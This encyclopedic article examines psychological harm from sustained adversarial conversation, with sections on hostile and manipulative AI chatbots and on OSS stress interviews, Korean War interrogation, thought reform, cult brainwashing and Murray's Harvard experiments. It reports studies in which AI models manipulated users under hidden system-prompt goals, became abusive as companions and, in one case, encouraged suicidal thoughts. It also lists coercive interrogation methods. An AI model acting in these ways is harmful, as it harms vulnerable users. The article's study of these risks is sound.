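# Sustained adversarial conversation with AI and psychological harm to individuals

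## What sustained adversarial conversation is, and what AI changes

Sustained adversarial conversation is an exchange of many turns in which one party, the adversarial interlocutor, sets out to defeat, upset or change the other, whether or not the other person asked for it. It happens when a debating coach spends an hour attacking a student's case, or when a detective spends a night pressing a suspect for a confession. Most of what psychologists know about the effects comes from conversations between people in police stations, prison camps and confrontational therapy groups, and from hostile debates with undergraduates that the psychologist Henry Murray staged in a Harvard laboratory between 1959 and 1962.

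With AI, the opponent can be a machine. An AI chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that learns to predict text and that its developer then tunes to behave as a helpful assistant. Such models tend towards sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or the users' own interests, but they can also oppose users. *Antagonistic AI* (Cai, Arawjo and Glassman, 2024) uses its title term for AI that is disagreeable, confrontational or challenging toward its user, and describes three types. Adversarial systems play against the user in a zero-sum game, argumentative systems oppose the user's beliefs or ideas, and personal systems attack the user's behaviour, appearance or character. A chess program is adversarial in this sense but is not a concern. Attacks on character are the obvious concern, though arguing against beliefs on which someone has built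 their life can come close to attacking their character.

### Disagreement, persuasion, manipulation and coercion

Disagreement, persuasion, manipulation and coercion overlap in everyday use, but one example shows how they differ. Suppose a student tells a chatbot about a plan to drop out of university. If the chatbot says only that the plan looks like a mistake, it is disagreeing. If it also sets out evidence about what happens to people who drop out, which the student can check and reject, it is trying to persuade. It is manipulating the student if, night after night, it brings up their earlier admission of feeling like a failure and presents dropping out as the proof. It is coercing the student if it threatens to send that admission to their parents unless they re-enrol.

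Google DeepMind researchers distinguish persuasion from manipulation by how each affects a person's reasoning. According to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence survives the person's scrutiny, while manipulation bypasses or weakens their ability to scrutinise. An earlier paper, *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), distinguishes manipulation, which relies on covert tactics, from coercion, which relies on overt ones.

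The target of an adversarial conversation usually knows they are under attack, so covertness is a poor test for it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) observes, nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure are hard to miss, yet people readily call them manipulative. Some philosophers therefore treat manipulation, or at least one form of it, as pressure that falls short of coercion. That account fits adversarial conversation better, but its boundary with coercion is unclear, since nobody can say exactly how much nagging amounts to force.

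Coercion has a narrower meaning in philosophy than in ordinary speech. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Coercion* stipulates that the term excludes mere disapproval, emotional manipulation and wheedling. It also sets out Robert Nozick's analysis, the most influential modern one. Roughly, P coerces Q when P credibly tells Q that doing something will bring a consequence that makes it less attractive than not doing it, and Q refrains partly for that reason. A coerced person may reason perfectly well but, under the definition in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), the coercer has left them only one acceptable option.

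By that standard, a chatbot that can only produce text will seldom coerce anyone, since its threats are hardly credible. An AI agent that can also send e-mail and publish posts could make credible threats. The psychologist Edgar Schein coined the term coercive persuasion for a mixed case, in which the pressure on a person's beliefs is verbal but something keeps the person from leaving the source of it. The compulsion comes from being unable to leave, and the arguments themselves may be quite ordinary.

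### How an AI comes to play the part

Some users ask for an opponent. Cai and colleagues tested two such tools on themselves, a "Debbie Downer" that harshly criticised any idea and a game in which the player had to agree, inventively, with personal insults. One of them found the critic useful enough to keep using it for work. In the same trials, one of them received a reply from the model Llama-2 that quitting smoking was a stupid idea. They concluded that agreeing to the treatment is not enough, because the insult game could help a player who was ready for the discomfort but might do more harm than good to one who was not. These are three designers' impressions of their own tools, but the point about readiness is hard to dispute.

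Someone other than the user may direct how the AI treats the user, usually through the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message and that the user normally cannot see. Akbulut and colleagues used system prompts to give Google's Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal in conversations with members of the public, and in one condition told it to use manipulative tactics, which it did. In August 2026 TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* described accounts, linked to the Cambodian town of Poipet, that used the chatbot for romance fraud and fake police scams. The aim can also be benign. *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) describes chatbots set up to talk with people who had posted toxic comments, in the hope of prompting reflection. Evidence of outright harassment by AI agents is still anecdotal. In November, Matias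 (2026) asked on social media whether anyone was collecting examples, and expected both deliberate and unintentional cases to become more common.

Harm can also occur without anyone intending it, when the model's behavior drifts. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found a direction in the internal activity of three openly available models that tracks how closely each keeps to its trained assistant character. Coding and how-to questions kept the models near that character, while emotional disclosures and questions that pushed a model to reflect on its own workings moved them away. In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama 3.3 70B ended up encouraging suicidal thoughts.

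Longer conversations give AI companions more opportunity to behave harmfully. *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as companions to simulated users and counted the dialogues in which the companion became manipulative, controlling, abusive or otherwise unsafe. The average share rose from 9.8% in one-turn dialogues to 28.1% in seven-turn ones. The outcome also depended on the model. At seven turns, the best model failed in about 5% of dialogues and the worst in 58%. Because the simulated users were instructed to press for the harmful behaviour, these figures measure how readily models give way under pressure, not how often ordinary conversations become unsafe.

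Drift can also return a model to its usual behaviour. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), models playing an assigned character were at first more willing than usual to answer harmful requests, but moved back towards their normal refusals as the dialogue went on. It is unclear how often drift ends in open hostility. *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (2024) classed 34.3% of the harmful behaviour it identified in the companion app Replika as harassment and violence, much of it sexual misconduct that began in role-play. This figure does not show how often such behaviour occurs per conversation.

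### What differs from a human opponent

A human opponent gets tired, goes home, forgets things, costs money and can feel ashamed. These limits apply only weakly, or not at all, to a chatbot.

- **Fatigue.** Software does not need sleep or a relief shift. It does lose the thread. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites research in which models strayed from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation, and suggests that sycophancy may pull them away from unsociable roles in particular. A machine told to be harsh may therefore go soft long before a determined human would.
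- **Availability.** The chatbot is there at three in the morning, when friends are asleep and the user perhaps ought to be.
- **Memory of disclosures.** A model can draw on anything the user has typed in the current conversation and, where the product stores it, in earlier ones. El-Sayed and colleagues stress that it can adjust its approach to each reply as it comes, and can move a person over a long exchange in steps too small to notice. How much personal knowledge adds is in dispute. Of the experiments that Akbulut and colleagues review, one found messages tailored to a person's psychological profile significantly more persuasive, and another found only small gains from personalisation.
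- **Cost.** An interrogator can work on one suspect at a time, while a single operator can run a great many chatbot conversations at once. El-Sayed and colleagues point to the consequence that no human reviews most of them.
- **Embarrassment.** Someone who reduces a stranger to tears risks remorse and a bad name. The commentator Markus Brinsa (2026), in *A Religion With No Church*, lists embarrassment among the ordinary social brakes that a chatbot lacks. The lack may also weaken the attack, since contempt from something with no standing in one's life could be easier to shrug off.

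### When the user can leave, and when not

But unlike a prisoner of war, the user can end the conversation at any time by closing the window. In *Taming Toxic Talk*, about a fifth of the conversations involved trolling or hostility from the human, and in many of these the participants gave up and left. Most unwelcome arguments with chatbots presumably end the same way.

Users who depend on the system are less free to stop. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, found users who addressed Claude as "Master" or "owner" and asked its permission for basic daily decisions, in some cases over more than a hundred exchanges. Compulsion is different, because the person may want to stop but carry on anyway. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, by the psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin (2026), describes compulsive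 use, broken sleep and withdrawal from human company as harms that can build up even when no single message looks unsafe.

Children have less say over what they use and less practice in judging when to stop. John Stuart Mill's remark about child labour, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that adults can in practice compel whatever they permit a child to agree to, also applies here. Adults face a similar constraint when an employer or a benefits office conducts required interviews by chatbot. The applicant can close the window only by giving up the job or the money, and the situation begins to resemble Schein's coercive persuasion. Closing the window does not stop an agent that harasses its target from new accounts or writes about the target elsewhere.

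Cai and colleagues note that people who can quit at any moment may still come away hurt, so participants in their design workshop proposed a debriefing after immersive sessions.

### Four outcomes

"Psychological harm" covers outcomes that require different kinds of evidence. A hostile exchange can cause passing distress, such as anger, shame or agitation that fades within hours or days, which researchers can record at the time. Detecting lasting symptoms, such as anxiety, low mood or sleeplessness that persist for weeks, requires following the person over time.

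A third outcome is a change in beliefs or memories. Akbulut and colleagues measured belief by having participants place themselves on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. A shift on this scale is not in itself a harm, since people also change their minds for good reasons. The last outcome is loss of control over one's own decisions. Sharma and colleagues found people who had sent messages that Claude drafted for them and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers count a change in behaviour or an act of deference as a loss of control only if the person's judgements and actions no longer express that person's values.

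These outcomes don't always occur together. A user may get furious without changing any beliefs, or may be content while handing over decision after decision. Conversations that Sharma and colleagues rated as moderately or severely risky for a user's beliefs, judgements or actions received more thumbs-up ratings than the baseline, so user approval is poor evidence of safety. It is also poor evidence in the "delusional spirals" of 2025 and 2026, in which user and chatbot built up a false belief by agreeing with each other.

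Transcripts are also limited as evidence, because two people can write similar sentences in very different states of mind, as Morrin points out, and the highest-risk patients sometimes say the least. For this reason, Sharma and colleagues mainly report the potential for harm. They found a severe risk of distorted beliefs in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, and the number of people whose beliefs actually changed is unknown.

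### Vulnerability, and the question "compared with what?"

A vulnerable person is one with a raised chance of any of these outcomes, whether because of the person, the situation or both. Liao and colleagues built their simulated users from both, combining mood, distress and habits of thought with money troubles, relationship status and social support. Someone with a history of psychosis may be safe enough in a settled week with family nearby, while someone without any psychiatric history may be at risk when short of sleep a few days after a bereavement. This is why Morrin wants safety tests to include users with no apparent vulnerability at the start.

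Sharma and colleagues saw signs of severe vulnerability in about one conversation in 300, and the risk of distorted beliefs and decisions mostly rose with the user's vulnerability. Lu and colleagues found that emotional vulnerability in simulated users was one of the things that pushed models out of character, so the people who are easiest to hurt may also be the most likely to encounter a model that is behaving badly.

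A bad outcome after a long argument with a chatbot does not show that the chatbot caused it. The person may have been getting worse already, and might otherwise have spent those nights brooding alone or fighting with a relative. Tappin argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that the size and even the direction of a chatbot's effect depend on what it replaces. In one experiment Tappin cites, fifteen minutes with the model GPT-3 reduced loneliness about as much as fifteen minutes with an anonymous stranger online, while watching YouTube or sitting with one's thoughts had no effect.

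The question a study of adversarial conversation answers depends on the comparison it makes. Comparing a hostile chatbot with a friendly one isolates the effect of hostility. Comparing it with a human opponent who uses the same words would show what the machine adds, and comparing it with no conversation would show the effect of taking part. Akbulut and colleagues had their control group read information cards as one-sided as the chatbot's arguments, so that any difference came from the conversation and not from seeing only one side.

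## Stress interviews and thought reform, and the later dispute over brainwashing

During the Second World War, psychologists and psychiatrists at the Office of Strategic Services (OSS), the American intelligence agency that preceded the CIA, interrogated recruits to try to identify those who would hold up under interrogation. Candidates spent three days taking tests at a country house called Station S, where each sat through a ten-minute "stress interview". The staff used it to rate emotional stability and the ability to keep up a false identity.

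*Assessment of Men*, the staff's 1948 account of the programme, describes the procedure. Candidates first had twelve minutes to prepare an innocent explanation for a fictional scenario in which a night watchman had caught them at nine in the evening going through secret files in a government building where they did not work. Answers such as "I don't remember" counted against them. They then went down to a dark basement room and sat on a hard chair facing a spotlight, with several staff members barely visible behind it.

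The questions were gentle at first, which often led candidates to relax and add unplanned details. The examiner then sped up, jumped between topics and demanded exact dates, addresses and telephone numbers. He might respond to a slip with sarcasm or a shout of "You're a liar". Sometimes the examiner turned sympathetic again, suggested that anyone might lie to protect their family, and resumed the attack if the candidate agreed. The examiner also repeated the candidate's testimony with small errors, such as rearranged digits in a telephone number, to see whether the candidate noticed. The staff allowed no smoking, no crossed legs and no looking away from the light. At the end the examiner announced that the candidate had failed, and the staff watched the reaction.

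The candidate went straight upstairs to a friendly interviewer, who offered an easy chair and a cigarette. This interviewer was supposed to reassure the candidate, but also to trick them into revealing who they really were. The staff believed that people are most likely to give themselves away when tension eases, and many candidates did so in this interview.

Ten minutes of this left some people incapacitated by anxiety, and little in their records predicted it. One refugee from Europe had talked his way free from the Gestapo. After the stress interview he asked to leave the OSS, lay awake all night and fainted during a test the next morning. Another man broke down after just reading the instructions. He imagined the staff would beat him, feared he would respond with an extreme act of violence, and sat sobbing on his bed.

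In another test, a candidate had ten minutes to direct two helpers in building a large wooden frame. The helpers were staff members disguised as workmen, who got in the way and mocked the candidate's competence, appearance and fitness to lead. More than one candidate hit a helper, and some begged to leave the programme. Others realised almost at once that the helpers were acting and stayed calm, so the effect of the insults depended greatly on what the candidate believed was going on.

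The tests upset people but were poor at predicting how they would perform. The staff correlated their ratings of emotional stability at Station S with later ratings of the same people's stability abroad. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 means a perfect one. The correlation was -0.14 with ratings by commanders, 0.03 with ratings by returning colleagues, and 0.12 with ratings by interviewers at a reassignment centre. The later ratings were also poor, because busy commanders often filled in forms for whole groups at one sitting and gave nearly everyone high marks.

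The figures on psychiatric breakdown look better. Two of the 2,372 people assessed at Station S later broke down badly enough to leave duty. The staff had rejected one of them and had doubts about the other. At the rate for the whole OSS, 52 in about 20,000, about six would have broken down. Nobody can say how much the stress interview contributed, because there were so few cases and the interview was one of many tests.

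The staff followed up with candidates to learn how well they worked, not whether the interview had hurt them. Their account therefore provides good evidence of immediate distress but almost none about whether symptoms lasted. Henry Murray was the programme's chief psychologist, and Chase (2000) describes his later experiments at Harvard.

### American prisoners in Korea

During the Korean War of 1950 to 1953, Chinese interrogators obtained false confessions of germ warfare from captured American airmen. Many Americans concluded that the Communists had found a way to take over the mind. They called this "brainwashing", a word the journalist Edward Hunter had already translated from a Chinese colloquialism. The CIA's *Brainwashing from a Psychological Viewpoint* attributed part of the alarm to the word itself, which suggested a secret oriental knowledge of drugs and hypnosis.

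Researchers who interviewed the returning prisoners found nothing so exotic. Albert Biderman studied the 235 airmen whom China released after the armistice, about half of whom had direct experience of attempts to extract a false confession. According to Biderman, in *Communist Attempts to Elicit False Confessions from Air Force Prisoners of War* (1957), the interrogators used methods that police and inquisitors had known for centuries. He sorted them into eight:

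- isolation, which deprives prisoners of support and makes them dependent on the interrogator
- monopolising attention, for example with darkness, bright light or a bare cell
- exhaustion through hunger, cold, lack of sleep or endless questioning
- threats, often vague ones
- occasional favours, which give a motive to comply and stop the prisoner getting used to hardship
- shows of complete knowledge and power, which make resistance seem futile
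- degradation through filth, insults and lack of privacy, until resisting seems to cost more self-respect than giving in
- enforcement of trivial rules, which makes obedience a habit

Biderman deliberately left physical torture off the list. Interrogators seldom used it systematically to get false confessions, and attempts that involved violence were especially likely to fail. The fear of violence was more useful to them. They also made men stand or sit at attention for very long periods, in one case day and night for a week with only brief breaks. A man in this position struggles against his own body, and for as long as he keeps standing, he believes the interrogator could do something worse.

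A prisoner who was ready to comply still had to work out what to confess, because the interrogators seldom told him. He had to guess his "crimes", invent the details, and make them fit both his captors' picture of the United States and the inventions of other prisoners. Then he had to show remorse in the right political language. Some men who seemed to be resisting did not yet know what to say. For many, finally understanding the demand was a relief and one of the few satisfactions available to them.

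Few airmen received the full treatment, and none of those who did came to behave entirely like the repentant criminal their captors wanted. Most complied only in part. They might confess and then retract, sign a statement full of deliberate contradictions, or admit to an act but refuse to express regret. A signed confession was therefore poor evidence that a prisoner had changed his mind. Biderman cited a parallel study, Wolff and Hinkle's *Communist Interrogation and Indoctrination*, as reaching much the same view of the methods. The study covered soldiers and civilians, including defectors and people who had resisted.

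Officials nevertheless told the press that one prisoner in three had collaborated. Time's *Collaboration in Korea* summarises Biderman's later rebuttal, which attributed most of this "collaboration" to trivial acts no prisoner could avoid, such as writing home on the only paper available, which had doves of peace printed on it.

### Lifton's interviews

Civilians held inside China went through a longer and more ambitious programme, which the Chinese authorities called thought reform. It combined confession, in which people exposed and renounced their past, with re-education, which was supposed to remake them as Communists. Cellmates who had already begun to reform carried out much of the programme. The authorities regarded thought reform as a cure for diseased thinking, and Mao Zedong compared it to removing an appendix.

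The psychiatrist Robert Lifton spent seventeen months in Hong Kong in 1954 and 1955 interviewing people who had come out of China. *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (Lifton, 1961) draws on interviews with 25 Westerners, most of them missionaries, who had spent one to five years in prison, and 15 Chinese intellectuals, most of whom had gone through reform at universities or "revolutionary colleges". He usually met the Westerners within days of their release and spent fifteen to twenty hours with each. One of them, a French doctor, had crossed the border five days earlier after three and a half years in prison. Before he would talk, he wanted to know whether Lifton was on the people's side or the imperialists'.

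From these interviews Lifton drew eight themes, which he offered as criteria for judging how closely any group resembles a thought reform programme:

- Milieu control: the group controls what people see, hear, read and say, and tries to reach their private thoughts.
- Mystical manipulation: leaders stage events and feelings so that they seem spontaneous, and justify this by a higher purpose.
- The demand for purity: the group divides the world into absolute good and evil, and sets a standard that nobody can meet, so everyone feels guilty.
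- The cult of confession: members must keep exposing their faults, including invented ones.
- Sacred science: the doctrine counts as both moral truth and scientific fact, and nobody may question it.
- Loading the language: stock phrases such as "bourgeois mentality" replace thought about difficult subjects.
- Doctrine over person: when experience contradicts the doctrine, the person must reinterpret the experience.
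- The dispensing of existence: the group decides who counts as a person with a right to exist.

These themes describe an environment and do not form a scale with a known point at which harm begins. In a 1989 preface, Lifton remarked that people trying to get members out of cults were using the chapter, and that cult leaders were reportedly also studying it to show that their groups did not fit them.

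Prison thought reform rarely turned Westerners into lasting converts to Communism. Only one of the 25 became one, and Lifton heard of one or two more among scores of others. When he revisited many of the 25 three or four years after their release, most were harsher about Communism than they had been before their arrest.

However, Lifton found that the treatment had left persistent fear and guilt, and some subjects were still compulsively weighing the accusations against them. Many also said that the ordeal had made them stronger and more sensitive to other people. Lifton took these reports seriously and compared the effect to the well-being that people sometimes feel after surviving other severe stress, but the evidence for it is the survivors' own descriptions of themselves.

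Lifton's Chinese subjects were refugees in Hong Kong. Many had left because they disliked thought reform, and anyone it had convinced was likely to have stayed in China and so been missed by the sample. The failure rate among Westerners is therefore little evidence of how well the programme worked on the Chinese people for whom the authorities had designed it.

### Schein's three stages

Edgar Schein had also interviewed returning prisoners of war and concluded that the indoctrination in the Korean camps was not very effective. The captors got collaboration mostly by breaking up the prisoners' social groups, usually without changing anyone's politics. A few American civilians released from Chinese prisons seemed different. They arrived in Hong Kong insisting that they had been spies and had deserved their punishment, although there was no evidence that they had spied.

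For *Coercive Persuasion* (1961), Schein, Schneier and Barker interviewed fifteen Americans, some of them three to five years after their imprisonment. They looked for people who had either changed under the full pressure of thought reform or successfully resisted it. The sample can therefore help explain how people change, but not how often they do.

Their model, taken from the psychologist Kurt Lewin, treats a belief as a balance between opposing forces. Suppose someone believes that people must always put themselves first. Having a father who thought the same and having succeeded by being selfish both support the belief, while guilt and a wish for affection work against it. Small shifts in these forces seldom change the belief, because people compensate for them. Lasting change requires three stages.

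*Unfreezing* upsets the balance, so the person feels a need to change. An interrogator can do this by adding pressure or by weakening whatever supports the old belief. For example, a prisoner might refuse to confess because he thinks confessing would be dishonest. His cellmates can make his life unbearable until he confesses, or convince him that it would not be dishonest. The conflict itself exhausts him, which adds to his wish to end it.

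*Changing* offers the person a new position through information, arguments or someone to imitate. *Refreezing* fits the new belief into the rest of the personality and surrounds the person with people who approve of it.

Schein and his co-authors found that in the prisons that ran the programme well, most of the unfreezing came from removing social and emotional support. Guards withheld letters or passed on only the bad news. Cellmates informed on one another, and prisoners could not form close relationships outside the work of reform. This helps explain why so few of Lifton's Westerners remained converts once they were home, among people who did not approve of their new beliefs. It also suggests that if someone has good friends to talk to afterwards, a hostile conversation may unsettle them but not change them for long.

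### The dispute over brainwashing without captivity

In the 1970s and 1980s the dispute over brainwashing moved from prisons to new religious movements, such as the Unification Church, and to commercial self-improvement courses. Most people in these groups were physically free to leave. If thought reform worked on them too, then talk and group pressure could produce much of the effect that had seemed to require imprisonment.

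The psychologist Margaret Singer and the sociologist Richard Ofshe, who had studied the confrontational drug-treatment community Synanon, argued in *Attacks on Peripheral versus Central Elements of Self* (1986) that the newer programmes were in one respect more dangerous than the Chinese ones. They held that the older programmes had mainly attacked peripheral parts of the self, such as political opinions and social roles, while the newer ones attacked central parts, such as a person's confidence in their own perceptions, emotions and memories of family life. People who give up a political opinion can still cope in their usual ways, but people who no longer trust their own perceptions may lose that ability.

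In *Thought Reform Programs and the Production of Psychiatric Casualties* (1990), Singer and Ofshe described the consequences as psychotic episodes in people with no known history of psychosis, along with post-traumatic stress, dissociation (a sense of detachment from oneself or the world) and severe anxiety.

The mechanism is plausible, and the individual cases may well be genuine. But the evidence came largely from clinical work with former members, who tend to seek help because something has gone wrong. Nobody can calculate a risk from such cases without knowing how many others went through the same programmes unharmed, and how many would have fallen ill anyway.

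Dole and Dubrow Eichel, both critics of cults, complained in *Some New Religions Are Dangerous* (1985) that new religions, unlike psychotherapy, resisted impartial research. They conceded that they therefore had to rely on the testimony of former members, but they could also point to documented abuses, including the deaths at Jonestown. Such abuses show that some groups were dangerous, but not that persuasion caused the damage.

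The American Psychological Association had asked Singer to lead a task force on deceptive and indirect techniques of persuasion and control. In May 1987 the association's Board of Social and Ethical Responsibility declined to accept the resulting report, saying it lacked scientific rigour and an even-handed critical approach. The board added in its memorandum that it did not have enough information to take a position on the issue, though opponents of the brainwashing theory often cite the decision as a verdict against the theory itself.

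The courts were divided. In *Molko v. Holy Spirit Association* (1988), the Supreme Court of California let former members of the Unification Church pursue a fraud claim that rested partly on coercive persuasion. The church's recruiters had hidden their affiliation, and the court held that people cannot guard against coercive persuasion if they do not know what they are entering.

Two years later, in *United States v. Fishman* (1990), a federal court in California took a stricter view. Steven Fishman, who was charged with mail fraud, wanted to argue that the Church of Scientology's influence had left him legally insane. The judge barred Singer and Ofshe from testifying about thought reform because scientists did not generally accept the theory for cases without physical force or the threat of it. The ruling concerned what a jury could hear and did not settle whether verbal pressure ever makes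 people ill.

The best figures come from the sociologist Eileen Barker's *The Making of a Moonie* (1984), which followed about a thousand people who had attended residential Unification Church workshops in the London area in 1979. Brainwashing supposedly took place at these workshops, yet about nine in ten guests did not join. Two years later, fewer than one in twenty were still full-time members. A technique that overrode the will would be unlikely to fail so often. Barker concluded that who joined depended a great deal on the guests' own characters and circumstances.

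Defenders of the theory replied that Barker had measured the wrong thing. In *The Blacklisting of a Concept* (1997), the sociologist Benjamin Zablocki argued that brainwashing explains why some committed members find it so hard to leave, and was never mainly a theory of recruitment. Most workshop guests never became committed members. Another reply is that people can be harmed without joining. Barker's figures would count a guest who went home badly shaken only as someone who did not join.

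Both replies have some merit, but neither provides the missing figures on harm. Barker's results are strong evidence against the idea that intense persuasion can convert almost anyone who is free to leave. Singer and Ofshe's cases are a reason to watch for serious reactions in a minority of people, whether or not their beliefs change.

### What a text conversation can reproduce

A chatbot can use only some of the captors' methods. The captors combined these methods, so the studies cannot show how much damage each did by itself. The table compares what captors did with what a text conversation can do, but it does not rank the methods by danger.

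| Coercive element | What captors did | Can text conversation supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Confinement | Chinese prisons held Lifton's Western subjects for one to five years. | **Not at all.** Any pressure to stay has to come from outside the conversation, for example from an employer. |
| Sleep loss | Interrogators and cellmates questioned prisoners through the night. | **Partly.** A chatbot cannot keep anyone awake, but an upset or absorbed user may stay up to continue. |
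| Isolation | Guards cut prisoners off from outsiders and prevented close friendships. | **Partly.** A chatbot can run down a user's friends or take up the time they would have had, but it cannot remove them. |
| Control of information | Schein and colleagues describe prisons that allowed only pro-Communist media and filtered the mail. | **Partly.** A chatbot controls what it tells the user and can mislead them, but they can look elsewhere. |
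| Forced confession | Prisoners had to admit to crimes, often without knowing what the interrogator wanted to hear. | **Partly.** A chatbot can press for admissions, suggest what they should be and bring up earlier disclosures. It usually has no way to punish a refusal. |
| Attack on identity | Cellmates and interrogators insulted prisoners and denounced their past lives. | **Yes.** This needs only words. |
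| Intermittent kindness | Interrogators alternated harshness with small favours, one of the methods on Biderman's list. | **Yes, as warmth and praise.** A chatbot cannot offer the food, rest or release that made favours so valuable to a prisoner. |

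## Henry Murray's disputation experiments at Harvard, 1959 to 1962

Between the autumn of 1959 and the spring of 1962, Henry Murray and his team at Harvard studied the personalities of a small group of undergraduates. In the second year, each student came in expecting to debate his philosophy of life, but a lawyer verbally attacked him instead. The study gives more direct evidence than the prison research of what hostile talk can do by itself, because nobody locked these students up, starved them or kept them awake. It is famous mainly because one of the students was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people and injured 23 between 1978 and 1995.

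The main source is Chase, a former philosophy professor who read the study's files for a magazine article in 2000 and interviewed some of Murray's assistants. Chase also quotes Murray's notes and 1963 paper on the debates, *Studies of Stressful Interpersonal Disputations*. The archive withheld Kaczynski's file from Chase because some journalists already knew Kaczynski's code name, "Lawful".

### What Murray wanted to measure

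Murray thought psychologists should study pairs of people, which he called dyads, rather than individuals. He had large hopes for this work. He believed that nuclear weapons had made world government necessary and that human personality would have to change quickly to make it possible. His notes from March 1959 give a more modest aim, to find ways to predict how each student would react to a "stressful dyadic proceeding". The research was to focus heavily on "degree of anxiety and disintegration".

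To test such predictions, the team needed to know a great deal about each student before the stressful event. Murray planned to give questionnaires to about 80 second-year students and choose 25 with extremely high, extremely low or middling scores on the personality scales. The team would then rank the 25 in about 700 ways and use a computer to find which rankings were correlated.

Chase counts 22 students in the experiment itself and does not explain what happened to the other three places. The archive's description of the data from Murray's *Multiform Assessments of Personality Development Among Gifted College Men, 1941-1965* lists five groups of about 20 men each, the first from the Harvard class of 1942 and the last, Kaczynski's, from the class of 1962.

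Kenneth Keniston, one of the researchers, told Chase he wasn't sure what the study's goals were. Ross Neissuler, a participant, told The Harvard Crimson in 2000 that Murray's studies "never seemed to have any particular application".

### From the essay to the film

To recruit students, the team asked whether they would help to solve "certain psychological problems" by taking tests or serving in experiments for about two hours a week, at the college's usual hourly rate. The recruiters did not say what the problems were, and their question gave no hint of an attack. Kaczynski later said someone had pressured him into taking part.

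Each student then had a month to write a short account of his philosophy of life and the principles he lived by. He also wrote an autobiography that had to cover topics such as toilet training, thumb-sucking, masturbation and erotic fantasies. Researchers interviewed him about his hopes and gave him dozens of tests. These included the Rorschach inkblot test and the Thematic Apperception Test, which Murray had helped develop and in which a person makes up stories about ambiguous pictures. Other tests involved finger painting, food preferences and associations with smells.

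When the student handed in his essay, the team told him he would soon debate its merits with someone who held a different philosophy. Murray wrote that the team announced "a talented young lawyer", but according to Chase, the team had led the students to expect another student like themselves. In either case, the students did not know that the lawyer had instructions to upset them as much as possible.

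On the day, the student sat in a brightly lit room facing a one-way mirror. A researcher attached electrodes to record his heart rate and breathing, and a camera filmed him through a hole in the wall. One student, code-named Cringle, compared the preparations to being strapped into an electric chair. The lawyer then began the attacks, which Murray described as "vehement, sweeping, and personally abusive". Murray's biographer Forrest Robinson, whom Chase quotes, wrote that they always frustrated the student and finally made him express real anger.

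Another student, code-named Trump, remembered the lawyer bouncing around and complimenting his suit. When a buzzer sounded, the lawyer turned sarcastic. Trump's first thought was to ask him outside to fight, but he was wired to the machines and being filmed, so he sat there fuming and couldn't think of anything to say.

Over the following year the team called each student back for several interviews about what he remembered of the debate. Sometimes they showed him the film and asked for his comments. Murray wrote in his paper that the student would see himself grimace, gesture, and begin sentences that he did not finish. In the last year Murray let his graduate assistants use the students for their own projects.

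### How long the attack lasted

By graduation, each student had spent about 200 hours on the study, at two hours a week over three academic years. Most of that time went on tests, interviews and writing. Some retellings wrongly describe it as 200 hours of abuse.

Kaczynski himself made the same correction in a letter about a Discovery Channel series that he understood to have shown him as the victim of repeated torture. Stejskal, a former FBI agent who had his own complaints about the series, published part of the letter in *The Unabomber and I Agree on One Thing*. Kaczynski wrote that the study had involved "one and only one unpleasant experience", which lasted about half an hour and was not torture in even the loosest sense. He said the rest was mostly interviews and paper personality tests.

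Kaczynski remembered the attack as lasting half an hour, or one four-hundredth of the study's 200 hours. This figure relies on his memory after more than fifty years, and it leaves out the later interviews, which other students may also have found unpleasant. But even if the attack lasted twice as long, it took up a tiny part of the study. It could still have been harmful, since the OSS stress interview was even shorter and incapacitated some candidates.

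### What the students remembered

The recollections that Murray's team collected soon after the debates clearly show that the session upset people. Cringle described sweating and a rising heartbeat as the lawyer made effective points against him. A student code-named Hinge felt that the lawyer was attacking him. The setting also caused distress. In the passage Chase quotes, a student code-named Naisfield complained about the bright lights and the sticky stuff on the electrodes, and Trump disliked the room before the debate started. The published accounts don't provide a way to separate the effect of the lawyer's words from that of the equipment.

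Chase quotes five men who described the session again about 25 years later. Cringle remembered anger and embarrassment, and a man code-named Drill remembered the lawyer's venom and his own "unabating rage". Locust had felt shocked and unable to reply. He was still asking what the point had been, and complained that the researchers had subjected him to an attack after promising a discussion. Hinge remembered being attacked and hating that his every movement and sound was recorded.

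The fifth, Ives, wrote to Murray at the time of his college reunion. He recalled that the lawyer was surprisingly hostile, and wrote, "I did not enjoy the experience." They had argued about whether a person can love all mankind or only someone in particular, and had discussed Natasha from *War and Peace*.

These letters show that a single hostile conversation can leave vivid and painful memories for decades, but they don't support the Harvard Crimson's report that the study "left some participants scarred for life". People also remember car accidents and failed exams for decades without being ill. None of the five describes lasting anxiety, depression or trouble sleeping, and Chase cites no survey of such symptoms. Chase also doesn't say how many of the other men replied, or whether some had forgotten the experiment.

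The study also had no comparison group of students who wrote the same essays and sat under the same lights but had a civil debate, so nobody can tell how the men would have fared without the attack. Some were already unhappy when they joined. Ives had written beforehand that he would hate himself for living a conventional life, and the researchers judged another student to be in considerable "distress, depression, and confusion".

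### Kaczynski and the dispute over cause

Kaczynski was about eighteen when he met the lawyer. The study began in his second year at Harvard, and the debates took place in the study's second year. Films and articles tend to dwell on sixteen, his age when he entered Harvard.

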